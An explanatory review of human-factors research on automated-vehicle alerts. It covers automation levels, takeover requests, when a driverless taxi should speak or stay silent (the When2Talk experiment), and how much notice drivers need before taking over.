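# Designing warnings and alerts for automated vehicles: effects on perceived safety, trust and interruption

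## What an automated car still has to tell the people inside

An automated vehicle is a car, bus or truck that can steer, brake and accelerate on its own for at least part of a trip. Its warnings and alerts are the sounds, lights, vibrations, spoken phrases and screen messages that inform the people inside that they must act or that something about the drive has changed. Much of the research concerns the moment when the automation hands over driving to someone who has been reading or watching a video. The same speakers and screens are also used for reminders to watch the road, explanations of sudden braking and notices about delays.

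Judging an alert takes more than one measure. A loud alarm may bring the driver's hands back to the wheel sooner but also make the driver more nervous about the car. A picture of the surrounding traffic may make a passenger feel safer without preventing crashes. Nearly every message also takes attention away from what the person was doing, and being free to do other things may be the reason for having the automation.

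### What the person has to do at each level

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0, where a human does all the driving, to 5, where the car could drive anywhere in any conditions. Lane departure warnings count as Level 0, and a car with either lane centering or adaptive cruise control is at Level 1, as Pandey (2021) explains in *Buzz Buzz*, a doctoral thesis on vibration cues for drivers. Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for designing alerts, and they differ in what the person still has to do.

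At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road all the time. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system, so the driver stays responsible throughout, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). Some Level 2 systems, sold as "hands-free", let the driver release the wheel on certain highways. The driver must still watch the road, which distinguishes these systems from "eyes-off" ones.

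Eyes-off driving begins at Level 3, or conditional automation, where the driver may stop watching the road under set conditions but must take over when asked. Fortune (2024) reported that the first American buyers of Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system, could turn to other activities until alerted to take over, but only in heavy daytime traffic, below 40 mph, on particular freeways in California and Nevada. When any of these conditions lapsed, the driver had to take over.

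A Level 4 car handles its own difficulties inside its service area, as driverless taxis do, so nobody on board needs to be able to drive. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, describes these taxi fleets as growing on three continents. However, Pandey notes that some Level 4 cars with steering wheels may still call on a driver.

As of early December 2026, eyes-off driving in private cars is rare. BMW does not offer its Level 3 system on the facelifted 7 Series, citing weak demand (Padeanu, 2026, *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*). Mercedes-Benz has paused Drive Pilot, the first Level 3 system on sale in the United States (TechSpot, *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*), although cars already sold may still have it. China approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, and one of them runs in a pilot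 fleet on designated routes (Xinhua, 2026, *Chinese smart cars accelerate from test track to commercial competition*).

A good deal of the research on handing back control concerns Level 3 cars, which few people can buy for now, although Ford and General Motors both plan eyes-off models for 2028 (Claims Journal, *Ford Will Offer Its First Eyes-Off Driver-Assistance System in 2028*, 2026). By contrast, Xinhua reports that 70.5 percent of new passenger vehicles in China had Level 2 by July 2026. Regular deactivation is one reason for the retreat from Level 3. S&P Global (2026) mentions it among the things that disappointed customers, and each deactivation during a drive means another request to take the wheel.

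### Four kinds of message

The messages in an automated car fall into four kinds, which differ in the action they call for.

| Message | Example | What the person should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Takeover request | An alarm and the words "Take over now" before a closed lane | Resume driving |
| Attention reminder | A seat vibration after the driver has looked at a phone for several seconds | Look at the road or hold the wheel |
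| Hazard notice or explanation | A highlight around a child at the curb, or "Slowing for roadworks" | Usually nothing; under partial automation, check the road |
| Non-urgent notification | "You will arrive four minutes later" | Read it when convenient, and perhaps make a choice |

A car issues a takeover request when its automation will soon be unable to handle the driving. The cause may be a hardware or software fault, or something outside the system's limits, such as Pandey's examples of a deer on the road and bad weather. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, describes the usual sequence under conditional automation. The car is driving while the driver watches a video. When the system reaches a situation it cannot handle, it issues the request and takes a precaution such as slowing down. The driver then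 has to stop watching the video, work out what is happening on the road and deliberately begin to steer or brake before the automation gives up control.

An attention reminder addresses a lapse in the driver's supervision, and the automation itself may be working well. *Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts* (Blanco, Atwood and colleagues, 2015), a study for the American road safety agency NHTSA, treated attention reminders and takeover requests as separate problems. It included three experiments with prototype cars on test tracks. Two of them, one at Level 2 and one at Level 3, compared ways of issuing a takeover request. The other, at Level 2, examined how to prompt a distracted driver to look up and whether the prompts kept working over time. Lasting effectiveness is a much greater concern for a reminder, which may sound several times in one commute,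 than for an alarm that sounds once a month.

Hazard notices and explanations are the hardest of the four to justify by what people do afterwards, because people often can't act on them. A passenger who learns that the car has detected a cyclist, for example, cannot brake. These messages can still keep a driver informed in case a takeover request follows, or calm someone who wonders why the car has stopped.

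The same event can call for different messages at different levels of automation. In a burst of heavy rain, a driver using partial automation is already responsible, so a hazard notice may be enough, with an attention reminder if the driver is looking elsewhere. Under conditional automation, the rain may exceed what the sensors can handle, in which case the car must issue a takeover request. A driverless taxi slows or pulls over, and the passenger mainly needs to know that the trip will take longer.

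People also have to be able to tell the messages apart. A driver who mistakes an explanation for a takeover request may grab the wheel when the car doesn't need help, and mistaking a takeover request for an explanation is worse. Pandey wanted to keep drivers informed about traffic without causing unnecessary takeovers. Pandey reasoned that because takeover requests usually engage several senses, drivers would be less likely to mistake a touch-only cue for one.

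### Which senses are already busy

Multiple resource theory, which the psychologist Christopher Wickens developed from around 1980, holds that the mind has several partly separate supplies of capacity, and that two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same supplies. The supplies differ by sense (sight or hearing), by the form of the information (words or spatial layout) and by stage of work (taking in and thinking, or acting). The theory explains why most people can listen to the radio while steering but far fewer can read, although reading is no harder than listening. Researchers later extended it to touch.

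A person watching a video is already using their eyes for the pictures and their ears for the dialogue. A written alert on another screen competes with the pictures, and a spoken alert competes with the dialogue, both as sound and as language. A chime still needs the ears but contains no words. A vibration in the seat uses a sense that the video leaves free, so the theory predicts that the viewer will notice it readily and miss the least of the video.

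Pandey tested something close to this. Participants played *Fruit Ninja*, a fruit-slicing screen game, while a simulated Level 4 car drove through five road and traffic scenarios. Some received vibration cues about the traffic and others received none. Those with cues answered more questions about the traffic correctly, looked up less often, and seem to have played the game equally well. They did not find the cues disruptive. These results fit the theory, but the study compared vibration only with no message, so it doesn't show whether a chime would have worked as well.

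A 2019 experiment by Yoon and colleagues, whose results Liang and colleagues tabulate, compared takeover requests made through different senses. Among people watching a video, the average takeover time (the seconds from the request to the first deliberate steering or pedal input) was 2.42 seconds for a visual request, 2.23 for a sound and 2.18 for a vibration. The theory predicts this order, but the gaps are small compared with the differences between people, since the standard deviation in each condition was more than a second. Among people talking on the phone, sound was the fastest single-sense request, at 2.32 seconds against 2.49 for vibration, although a simple reading of the theory would have put sound last because their ears were busy.

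One likely reason is that the theory describes doing two things at once, while a takeover request is meant to end one of them. It doesn't matter if the alert interferes with a phone call that has to stop anyway. If so, the theory is a better guide for hazard notices and non-urgent notifications, which a person should be able to take in while watching a film. It is also of little help in explaining what follows a takeover request, because the driver then has to watch the road whichever sense the alert uses.

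### Feeling safe, trusting the car and knowing what is happening

Perceived safety is how safe a person says they feel, which is separate from the actual risk. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Trust is a person's willingness to depend on the car when its failure could hurt them. The two often rise and fall together, but a passenger may trust the car's driving completely and still feel unsafe with a truck close behind.

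Designers should aim for calibrated trust, which matches what the automation can do. A driver who reads email in a Level 2 car trusts it too much, while one who keeps seizing the wheel on an empty, straight highway that the car handles well trusts it too little and gets little benefit from the automation. An alert can correct either error, for instance by making a limit of the system obvious before the driver encounters it.

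Mica Endsley's 1995 definition of situation awareness, which Pandey adopts, has three parts: noticing what is around, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. For example, a driver notices a truck in the next lane, understands that the lane is about to end and expects the truck to pull in. Automation tends to weaken all three. Drivers watch less carefully, rely on the system too much and have less to keep them engaged, and non-driving tasks make the loss worse. The loss matters most in the seconds after a takeover request, when a driver can have both hands on the wheel and still not know about the truck.

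Interruptibility is how ready a person is to receive a message without undue disruption to what they are doing, and it can change within seconds. Someone who has just finished an email is easy to interrupt, but may lose their train of thought if interrupted halfway through a sentence. Interruptibility hardly matters for a takeover request, which cannot wait, but it is the main consideration for news of a four-minute delay.

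An alert can raise perceived safety while leaving the risk unchanged or even increasing it. Suppose a Level 2 car fails to detect one in every hundred pedestrians who step into its path, and its driver, watching the road, brakes for nine in ten of those it misses. Then nobody brakes for one pedestrian in a thousand. Now the maker adds a display that draws a green outline around each pedestrian the car detects, and changes nothing else. The driver sees the outlines and says she feels much safer. If she watches the road as carefully as before, the risk is unchanged. But if she relies on the outlines, looks away more and brakes for only six in ten of the pedestrians the car misses, nobody brakes for four in a thousand, which is four times the original risk.

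The display's effect on safety depends on how the driver uses it. If she learns to look for people without an outline, she might catch more than nine in ten, and the same green lines would then make the car safer. A questionnaire about how safe she feels would not show whether this had happened. Conversely, a harsh alarm can frighten a driver into a good response but may leave her feeling less safe than before.

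### What a driving simulator study is

Much of the evidence on alerts comes from driving simulators, which can present every participant with the same hazard at the same moment without anyone getting hurt. A participant sits in a real or mock car cabin, or at a desk with a steering wheel and pedals, in front of screens that show a computer-generated or recorded road. The simulated automation drives while the participant plays a game or watches a video. An alert goes off at a moment the researchers have chosen. They record when the participant looks up, steers and brakes, and afterwards ask about trust, comfort or annoyance.

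That last advantage is also a weakness, especially for studying perceived safety, because participants know they cannot crash. Response times in simulators may not match those in real cars either. Liang and colleagues compared two sets of takeover times. The average was 1.14 seconds in 1,143 cases from four vehicle manufacturers, which they use to represent real cars, and 2.72 seconds in 520 cases from the research literature, where study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. They interpret the gap as evidence that simulators and real cars can produce substantially different results. The comparison is rough, because the manufacturers' figures come from test drivers whose job was to watch the road, while many participants in the published experiments were busy with something else when the takeover request came.

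## Deciding whether an event needs an alert at all

On a ten-minute ride, a car may yield to a pedestrian, slow behind a bus, steer around a parked van and take a detour that adds a minute. For each event, the designer can have the car alert the occupant at once, delay the message until a better moment, or give no alert. Frequent alerts interrupt the occupant more and will also produce more false alarms, but too few can leave the occupant uneasy.

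Most people seem to prefer explanations at risky moments to continuous information about the car's behavior. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) reports this preference among passengers on a real road, summarizing an experiment by Kim, Yeo and colleagues in *What and When to Explain?*. In *To Explain or Not to Explain*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked 18 people to watch 38 driving clips as if they were passengers and rate from 1 to 10 how much each clip needed an explanation. Average ratings for the clips ranged from 2.27 to 8.22. Participants tended to agree about near-crashes and disagree about ordinary driving. The standard deviation within a clip averaged 2.97, which is large on a ten-point scale, so any fixed rule about ordinary events will annoy some passengers and leave others wanting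 more explanation.

### Ranking messages by importance

ISO (2021), the international standards body, publishes a procedure for ranking a car's messages to its driver by criticality and urgency, and confirmed it as current in 2026. Criticality is the severity of the most likely accident or malfunction if the driver misses or ignores the message. Urgency is the time within which the driver must act or decide for the message to be useful. At least five evaluators rate each message on a four-step scale for both criticality and urgency, and a weighted combination of the two ratings gives its priority. They rate the same message separately for each driving situation, because a malfunction notice has different implications for a driver starting the car than for one relying on the faulty system at speed.

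The procedure assumes that the listener is driving. A passenger in a driverless taxi can rarely prevent an accident, so almost none of the taxi's messages would count as critical by this definition. A message may still be useful because it lets the passenger change the trip, prepare for a jolt or stop worrying.

A ranking shows which of two competing messages should go first, but the designer must also decide how forcefully to present each one. Many researchers use a five-level scale that Matthews, Dey and colleagues devised for displays at the edge of people's attention (*A toolkit for managing user attention in peripheral displays*, 2004).

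| Level | What the alert does | Driving example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demand action | Continues until the person responds | A takeover request before a closed lane |
| Interrupt | Pulls attention away from the current activity | A spoken "Pulling over for an ambulance" during a film |
| Make aware | Gets noticed without stopping the activity | A light strip that changes color as fog thickens |
| Change blind | Updates so quietly that only someone looking will find out | An arrival time that moves from 2:32 to 2:33 |
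| Ignore | Shows nothing | A small steering correction within the lane |

"Change blind" refers to people often missing a change that happens during a blink or an eye movement. In *Change Blind Information Display for Ubiquitous Computing Environments*, Intille proposed using this limit to update screens without disturbing anyone nearby. In *A Taxonomy of Ambient Information Systems*, Pousman and Stasko replace "ignore", the lowest level of the scale, with information that people must call up for themselves. This works well in a taxi, where the trip screen can show a short delay to anyone who checks, without an alert.

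One device can serve several levels. Kunze, Marshall and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Variables for the Communication of Uncertainties Using Peripheral Awareness Displays*, showed 25 people a light strip on top of the center console and asked them to rate, on a seven-point scale, how interrupting they would find different ways of signaling that the automation was unsure. A change of color scored 2.24 and a change in pulse rate scored 4.60. A designer could therefore use color to make the occupant aware of an event and reserve pulsing for events that should interrupt them.

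### The When2Talk experiment

The scale covers how strongly to alert someone but leaves out the option of waiting. *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) tested all three options in one experiment. Its 41 participants wore virtual reality headsets and rode in the front passenger seat of a simulated Level 4 car. They could see their own hands and a real phone through an opening in the virtual scene.

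Participants did three activities during the rides: watching the road, doing a phone counting task that paused now and then for advertisements, and watching a video on the phone with no planned breaks. Each activity came with two scripted events, one the researchers considered high priority and one they considered low priority.

Each participant rode under two policies, and about half started with each one. Under the always-speak policy, the car played a recorded message as soon as any event began. Under the selective policy, it played a message immediately for one event, after 20 seconds for two and not at all for the other three. When an event had a message under both policies, the recording was the same. After each event, participants rated from 1 to 7 whether the car's decision to speak, wait or stay silent was appropriate, whether they trusted that decision, whether the car's communication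 had unnecessarily interrupted them, and whether it had helped them understand the event.

Averaged over the six events, the selective policy cut rated interruption from 3.71 to 2.14 and raised appropriateness from 4.50 to 5.09. Trust was almost unchanged (4.95 and 4.96), and usefulness fell from 4.51 to 3.71. Results varied widely between events. Each pair of figures in the table gives the rating under the always-speak policy first, then the rating under the selective policy.

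| Event (priority) | Passenger's activity | Selective policy | Appropriateness | Interruption | Trust | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency vehicle (high) | Counting task | Spoke at once | 6.05, 6.07 | 1.90, 2.46 | 5.88, 5.56 | 5.88, 5.93 |
| Later arrival time (low) | Counting task | Waited | 4.17, 5.20 | 4.02, 2.56 | 4.44, 4.88 | 3.98, 4.22 |
| Blocked drop-off (high) | Video | Waited | 4.05, 5.00 | 4.34, 2.51 | 4.73, 5.00 | 5.10, 4.78 |
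| Mild slowdown (low) | Video | Stayed silent | 3.68, 5.20 | 4.39, 2.20 | 4.29, 4.98 | 3.56, 2.44 |
| Work zone (low) | Watching the road | Stayed silent | 4.37, 4.61 | 3.90, 1.63 | 5.05, 4.71 | 3.85, 2.51 |
| Pedestrian crossing (high) | Watching the road | Stayed silent | 4.66, 4.46 | 3.68, 1.49 | 5.29, 4.63 | 4.71, 2.39 |

The car gave the same immediate message about the emergency vehicle under both policies, so this event shows how much ratings can differ when the car's behavior does not. Passengers approved of the message under both policies but rated it about half a point more interrupting under the selective one, perhaps because a voice stands out more in a quieter ride. The interruption gaps for the other five events were much larger, from 1.46 to 2.27 points.

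Passengers found news of a later arrival less interrupting, more appropriate and about as useful when it was delayed until an advertisement instead of delivered while they were counting.

Delaying the message about the blocked drop-off also helped. People rated the delayed message as far less interrupting than the immediate one, even though the video had no planned breaks and the message still arrived while they were watching. Reaching a natural pause therefore cannot be the only benefit of delay, but the experiment does not show what the other benefits are.

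Omitting the alert worked most clearly for the mild slowdown, where appropriateness ratings rose by a point and a half. Passengers absorbed in a video apparently did not want to be told about such a small change in speed.

The case for silence is weaker for the work zone and the pedestrian. The researchers kept the car quiet partly because passengers were watching the road and could see both events themselves. But the appropriateness ratings hardly changed for either event, and the usefulness rating for the pedestrian event fell by more than two points.

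This pattern partly reflects what passengers were asked. Silence was almost bound to score low on both interruption and usefulness, because a message that isn't played can't interrupt passengers or help them understand an event. The three silent events accounted for nearly all of the overall fall in usefulness. Appropriateness is a fairer test, and silence was rated more appropriate than a message only for the slowdown. The case for delay is stronger, because passengers heard the same message under both policies and still preferred to hear it later.

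The evidence that the selective policy is more appropriate is also weaker than the evidence that it interrupts less. When participants judged each policy as a whole after three rides, they rated the selective one as much less disruptive (2.02 against 3.98). They also rated it higher on appropriateness, trust and satisfaction, but those differences were small enough to be due to chance.

### What passengers lose when the car stays silent

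A spoken message describes an event and shows that the car has detected it. A passenger who can see a pedestrian may not need the description but may still want the confirmation. One participant told Hamid and colleagues that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event." Others saw no point in hearing about things they could see through the windshield. Several said a short acknowledgment would be enough, with the details given later or left out.

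The unchanged average trust score probably also masks opposite changes. Participants rated their trust in the car's decision about when to speak, not in its driving, and they did not rate how safe they felt. Trust in that decision fell for the pedestrian and rose for the slowdown. Neither change was statistically significant alone, but the effect of the policy differed reliably between high-priority and low-priority events.

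*How Should Automated Vehicles Communicate Critical Situations?* (Colley, Krauß and colleagues, 2021) used virtual reality to simulate a child, a dog and a person with a visual impairment crossing unexpectedly in front of an automated car. The 20 participants reported less trust and lower perceived safety when the car displayed nothing than when it showed what it had detected. The displays were visual, so the result supports giving some sign of detection but does not show that the sign should be spoken.

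Passengers who trust automated cars less tend to want more confirmation. Before the rides, Hamid and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust in automated cars from 1 to 7. The higher the rating, the more a participant tended to favor the selective policy over the always-speak one, with correlations of .79 for appropriateness, .72 for trust in the car's decisions and .64 for usefulness. The correlation for interruption was weak and could be due to chance. Wary passengers seem to have found the extra messages about as intrusive as everyone else did, but thought them worth having.

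By a rough estimate from the published averages and spreads, a straight line through the appropriateness ratings would cross zero at a starting trust of about 2.8. Passengers below that level would tend to judge constant speech the more appropriate policy. The average participant started at 3.51, not far above it, so a taxi company whose customers are mostly nervous first-time riders could get the opposite overall result from the same two policies. Colley and colleagues cite consistent evidence from interviews with 56 people, who wanted more feedback the less they trusted the car in a given situation.

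The correlation compares different people at one time, so it doesn't show that silence makes people distrustful, or that a passenger who gains trust will come to prefer silence. Following the same riders over their first twenty trips would be a better test, and would show whether a car should give frequent alerts at first and fewer later.

The headset also measured pupil size during the two events that passengers saw while watching the road. When the pedestrian crossed, pupils widened by an average of 0.16 millimeters if the car was silent and narrowed by 0.06 if it spoke. In the work zone, they widened by 0.26 millimeters if the car was silent and 0.17 if it spoke. Hamid and colleagues take this as a sign that, without narration, passengers still responded to what they saw. That is plausible, but pupils widen with interest, mental effort and alarm, so the larger response could equally mean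 that passengers were working harder to interpret the scene or were worried.

### When the occupant may have to drive

The participants were 19 to 30 years old, three-quarters were men, and most had never ridden in an automated car. The researchers chose in advance what the selective policy would do for each event, rather than using a sensor to predict a good moment to speak. Each event had only one alternative to immediate speech, so the experiment cannot show whether silence would have worked better for the blocked drop-off or whether a delay would have worked better for the slowdown.

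These passengers never had to take over, which is a more serious limit when applying the results to other kinds of car. If a passenger misses a message about a work zone, the ride continues as before. A driver under conditional automation may have to steer through the work zone half a minute later, so an early message can help the driver prepare.

Pakdamanian, Kraus and colleagues (2022), in *Enjoy the Ride Consciously with CAWA*, tested such messages with 20 people in a simulated Level 3 car. About 40 seconds before each takeover request, participants received a gentle prompt to pay attention. They took over more safely when the form of the prompt suited what they were doing than when it was always spoken. Because participants got a prompt in both conditions, the experiment does not show that a prompt is better than silence. An earlier study that Pakdamanian and colleagues describe comes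 closer to showing this. Drivers who heard a warning 20 seconds before the request left their other task sooner and looked at the road more closely.

However, more information does not always help drivers, and choosing alerts by what drivers like could make driving less safe. In *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, Wang reports a simulator study of 39 people in which drivers preferred more information, though it might slow their response to hazards. Shen and colleagues describe an experiment by Koo and colleagues on partly automated driving that found almost the reverse. Messages that gave both the car's action and the reason for it led to the safest driving, but drivers felt worse.

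The car can also stop a spoken message partway through. Researchers at the University of Potsdam built a speech assistant that breaks off when the driving becomes demanding. In a simulator, it distracted manual drivers much less than an assistant that could not interrupt itself. A long explanation is therefore less risky if the car can stop it midway.

### Three events worked through

Suppose a driverless taxi has one passenger. For each event, its designer asks how much worse off the passenger would be without knowing about it, whether the passenger can already see what is happening, and whether the information will still be useful in a minute.

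In the first event, a street closure will force the taxi to stop 300 meters from the address. The passenger has a heavy suitcase and is watching a film. The passenger needs to know about the closure because there is still time to choose a better stopping place, and nothing outside the window shows the problem. The information is useful only until the taxi passes the last turn toward the alternative, which is two minutes away. The taxi should speak at the first pause in the film, or after a minute if there is none. If the street reopens before then, the taxi should drop the message.

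When the taxi slows from 30 to 25 mph behind a bus, it should stay silent. The passenger loses nothing by not knowing, and the information is useless ten seconds later. This holds even if the passenger is looking at a phone and cannot see the bus, because the slowdown in *When2Talk* happened during a video, and silence gained more approval there than anywhere else.

Finally, a child runs out between parked cars and the taxi brakes hard while the passenger is looking straight ahead. The passenger wants to know within a second or two whether the car has detected the child, so the car should either speak immediately or say nothing. The child is in plain view, which favors silence, but the stakes are high and the passenger may want to know that the braking was deliberate. The closest event in the experiment, the pedestrian crossing, produced no clear winner on appropriateness. A sensible compromise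 is a very short message, such as "Stopping for a child," with a quieter setting for passengers who don't want it. This follows several participants' requests, but Hamid and colleagues did not test short acknowledgments, which they list as a subject for future studies.

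## Choosing how early to ask the driver to take over

When a car under conditional automation approaches something it cannot handle, it has to interrupt its driver, and the designer's main choice is how much notice to give. The time budget is the number of seconds between the takeover request and the point where the car reaches the hazard or the automation's limit. The driver has to act before understanding the road if the budget is too short, and may put off responding if it is very long.

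### From the alert to a stable car

Suppose a driver is reading a book on a motorway when the car sounds a takeover request because of a crash ahead. She has to notice the alert, look up, put the book down, and get her hands to the wheel and her foot to the pedals. She also has to work out what is blocking the lane, check whether the next lane has room, and choose between braking and steering. After she acts, she is still steadying the car for some seconds. The steps overlap, and a driver in a hurry may brake before checking the mirror.

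Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, list several points that researchers time in this sequence: the first eye movement, the moment the eyes reach the road, the moment the hands reach the wheel, and the first intervention, which marks the takeover time. Many experiments count an input as deliberate once the steering wheel has turned 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved 10 percent. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, drivers took longer to move their arms from the other task to the controls than to perceive and process the alert.

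Takeover time is measured only up to the driver's first input, so it doesn't measure how well the driver understood the scene or how long the car took to settle. For example, a driver who brakes hard after 1.5 seconds has a good takeover time even if she didn't check behind her.

Time budgets sound more generous in seconds than they look on the road:

| Speed | Distance in 3 seconds | Distance in 7 seconds | Distance in 10 seconds |
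| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 km/h | 50 m | 117 m | 167 m |
| 100 km/h | 83 m | 194 m | 278 m |
| 130 km/h | 108 m | 253 m | 361 m |

To give 10 seconds' notice of a stopped truck at 130 km/h, the car must recognize the truck from 361 meters away. If its sensors pick out the truck only at 200 meters, it can give at most about 5.5 seconds' notice. It can give more notice before the end of a motorway or of the approved area, because it can know about these from a map many kilometers ahead.

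These distances assume that the car holds a constant speed. The car can give the driver more time by slowing as it issues the request. Gentle braking at 2 meters per second squared from 130 km/h would extend a 7-second time budget to about 9.5 seconds, though drivers behind would have to slow as well.

### What makes drivers faster or slower

Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Only five of the studies used a real car. The researchers analyzed the times in three ways because each method has a different weakness.

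The researchers first compared pairs of conditions from the same experiment that differed in one respect, such as whether the driver was holding a phone, and averaged the differences. This method comes closest to showing cause and effect, but each comparison rested on only 4 to 17 studies. They then correlated 18 features of the experiments with takeover times across the whole collection. This used far more data, but the effects of features that tend to occur together are hard to separate. Finally, they used a statistical model to estimate the effect of each feature while holding the others constant and allowing for takeovers being generally faster in some studies than in others.

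The table compares the model's estimates with the differences found within experiments. The model's baseline takeover time is 2.15 seconds. This is for a driver in a car at Level 3 or above who is doing a hands-free visual task, has no other traffic to consider, and receives an urgent request that includes a sound.

| Change | Average difference within experiments | Model's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
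| More time available | 1.35 s slower | 3.43 s when urgency is low |
| Holding a device | 1.33 s slower | 2.71 s |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 s slower | 2.58 s |
| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | 0.29 s slower | 2.15 s, against 1.95 s without a visual task |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 s faster | Not in the model |

The model works on a logarithmic scale, so its effects multiply. Holding a device multiplies takeover time by 1.26, and nearby traffic multiplies it by 1.20. A driver holding a phone in traffic would therefore need about 2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20, or 3.25 seconds, to take over after an urgent request.

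Participants in 92 of the 129 studies went through more than one condition, and drivers took over about a second faster the second time. Because of this practice effect, published averages probably underestimate how long a driver takes to take control when they haven't had a takeover request in months.

The meta-analysis found no consistent effect of age. Six studies compared younger and older drivers, some with average ages as far apart as 20 and 70, and showed no clear difference. Across all the studies, older groups were somewhat slower (a correlation of .22), but age did not improve the statistical model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older participants took part in different kinds of experiments, and that older drivers may compensate for slower reactions by driving more cautiously and getting less absorbed in other tasks. Results still vary between experiments. In one listed in Liang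 and colleagues' review, older drivers who had been reading averaged 4.33 seconds and younger ones 3.61.

### Why more notice makes takeovers slower and often better

Drivers take longer to respond when a takeover request gives them more time. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021), in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, found the same pattern in a meta-analysis of 36 simulator papers. The slower response mostly reflects what drivers choose to do, though it could look like a failure of the alert. Zhang and colleagues borrow a distinction from research on ordinary braking between how fast a driver is able to respond and how fast the driver has reason to. A driver with ten seconds can check the mirrors and sit up properly before touching the controls, while one with three seconds has to steer or brake at once and often does so harshly.

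Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, cite an estimate that each extra second of warning adds 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to takeover time. If so, the driver gains 0.7 to 0.8 seconds to deal with the hazard for every second of warning added. For example, a driver who responds in 2.9 seconds when given 7 seconds of warning has 4.1 seconds left. Given 10 seconds, she responds in 3.5 to 3.8 seconds and has 6.2 to 6.5 left. At 130 km/h, she starts to act 76 to 87 meters farther from the hazard, even though she takes 0.6 to 0.9 seconds longer to respond.

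The effect of a longer time budget on takeover time varies widely between experiments. Based on averages in Liang and colleagues' review, takeover time rose by about 0.40 seconds per added second when Gold and colleagues lengthened the budget from 5 to 7 seconds, but by only 0.13 seconds when Dogan and colleagues lengthened it from 4 to 8. In both experiments, drivers still had most of the added time for the maneuver.

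An experiment by Huang and Pitts, in *Takeover requests for automated driving*, shows why takeover time is a poor target on its own. Drivers took over slightly faster with a 4-second warning than with a 7-second one (1.75 seconds on average against 1.79), but their takeovers were worse. The shorter warning left them almost three seconds less to maneuver after they responded.

The best lead time also depends on the goal. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* summarizes one study in which drivers reacted fastest when given 3 seconds, but reacted most safely and with the least effort when given 7. In another study, drivers' situation awareness was best with 16 to 30 seconds.

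### How much time is enough

In their meta-analysis, Zhang and colleagues do not recommend a time budget, and they warn against basing one on their average takeover times, because crashes depend on the slowest responses and the averages omit drivers who never responded. They also found that conditions with longer average takeover times had a wider spread (a correlation of .82), so whatever slows the typical driver tends to slow the slowest drivers even more.

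By a rough calculation, the slowest drivers may take about twice the average time to respond. One experiment in Liang and colleagues' review gave drivers 7 seconds' notice. Young drivers who were talking on the phone in heavy traffic took an average of 3.66 seconds to make a first input, with a standard deviation of 1.24. If their times followed a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, about one driver in a hundred would need at least 7.5 seconds. Notice of twice the average time would run out before that driver responded.

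To work out how a designer should set the time budget, Liang and colleagues divide it into the takeover time that the car predicts for the driver and a takeover buffer, which is the time left to avoid the hazard by steering or braking. In the experiments they tabulate, the suggested budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. Takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds, which left an average buffer of 6.00 seconds.

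That average deserves some caution because it depends on which budgets the researchers tested. In eight of the eleven experiments in their table, the researchers recommended the longest budget they had tested or a longer one. Several experiments compared only two budgets, such as 4 and 7 seconds. The 7-second budget may therefore be popular in this field as much because researchers chose to test it as because drivers need it. Gold and colleagues, whose 2013 experiment is often cited for the figure, noted that drivers had low situation awareness with 7 seconds.

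How early to ask also depends on speed. Tanshi and Söffker, whose work the review also covers, judged 7 seconds suitable at 100 to 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h. Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers 10 seconds to take over, according to *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025).

### Notice and trust

In a 2024 simulator experiment by Wu and colleagues, 28 participants received takeover requests 3, 7, 11 or 15 seconds ahead, through seven combinations of modalities. They trusted the car more when it gave longer notice, and collisions damaged their trust. Modality was not significantly related to trust, although with so few participants the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

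Liang and colleagues report average takeover times of 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds, from the shortest notice to the longest. With 3 seconds' notice, drivers had on average less than one second left after their first input, compared with about four seconds when they had 7 seconds' notice. Some of the gain in trust may have come from avoiding crashes, and some from feeling less rushed.

A driver's trust can rise without matching what the car can do. A driver who has received 15 seconds' notice at a dozen motorway exits may come to expect it everywhere, even when a load falls off a truck and the car can give only four. Designers who give long notice wherever possible should therefore make clear to drivers that some requests will come with much less.

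### Can a request come too early?

Liang and colleagues describe an upside-down U, in which results improve as the time budget grows, reach a peak, and then slowly decline. One reason they give for the decline, citing Huang and Pitts, is that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. At 130 km/h, a driver who looks up 30 seconds before a closed lane is more than a kilometer away from it and may see nothing wrong.

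The evidence is much better for the rising side of the curve than for the falling side. The curve was sketched to guide future research rather than fitted to data, and few experiments have tried time budgets long enough to test the decline. Wan and Wu, whose study is in the review, tested six budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and considered 10 seconds acceptable. Safety did not improve much beyond a certain point, but that does not show that longer budgets are harmful. In a study of older people, participants preferred 45 seconds to 15.

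People put off responding when they can. In an experiment that Zhang and colleagues mention, participants who saw a 60-second countdown took over after 19.8 seconds on average (standard deviation 9.3), with about two-thirds of the countdown remaining. But an early request probably still needs to show the time running out, or to be followed by a second alert for anyone who has gone back to reading.

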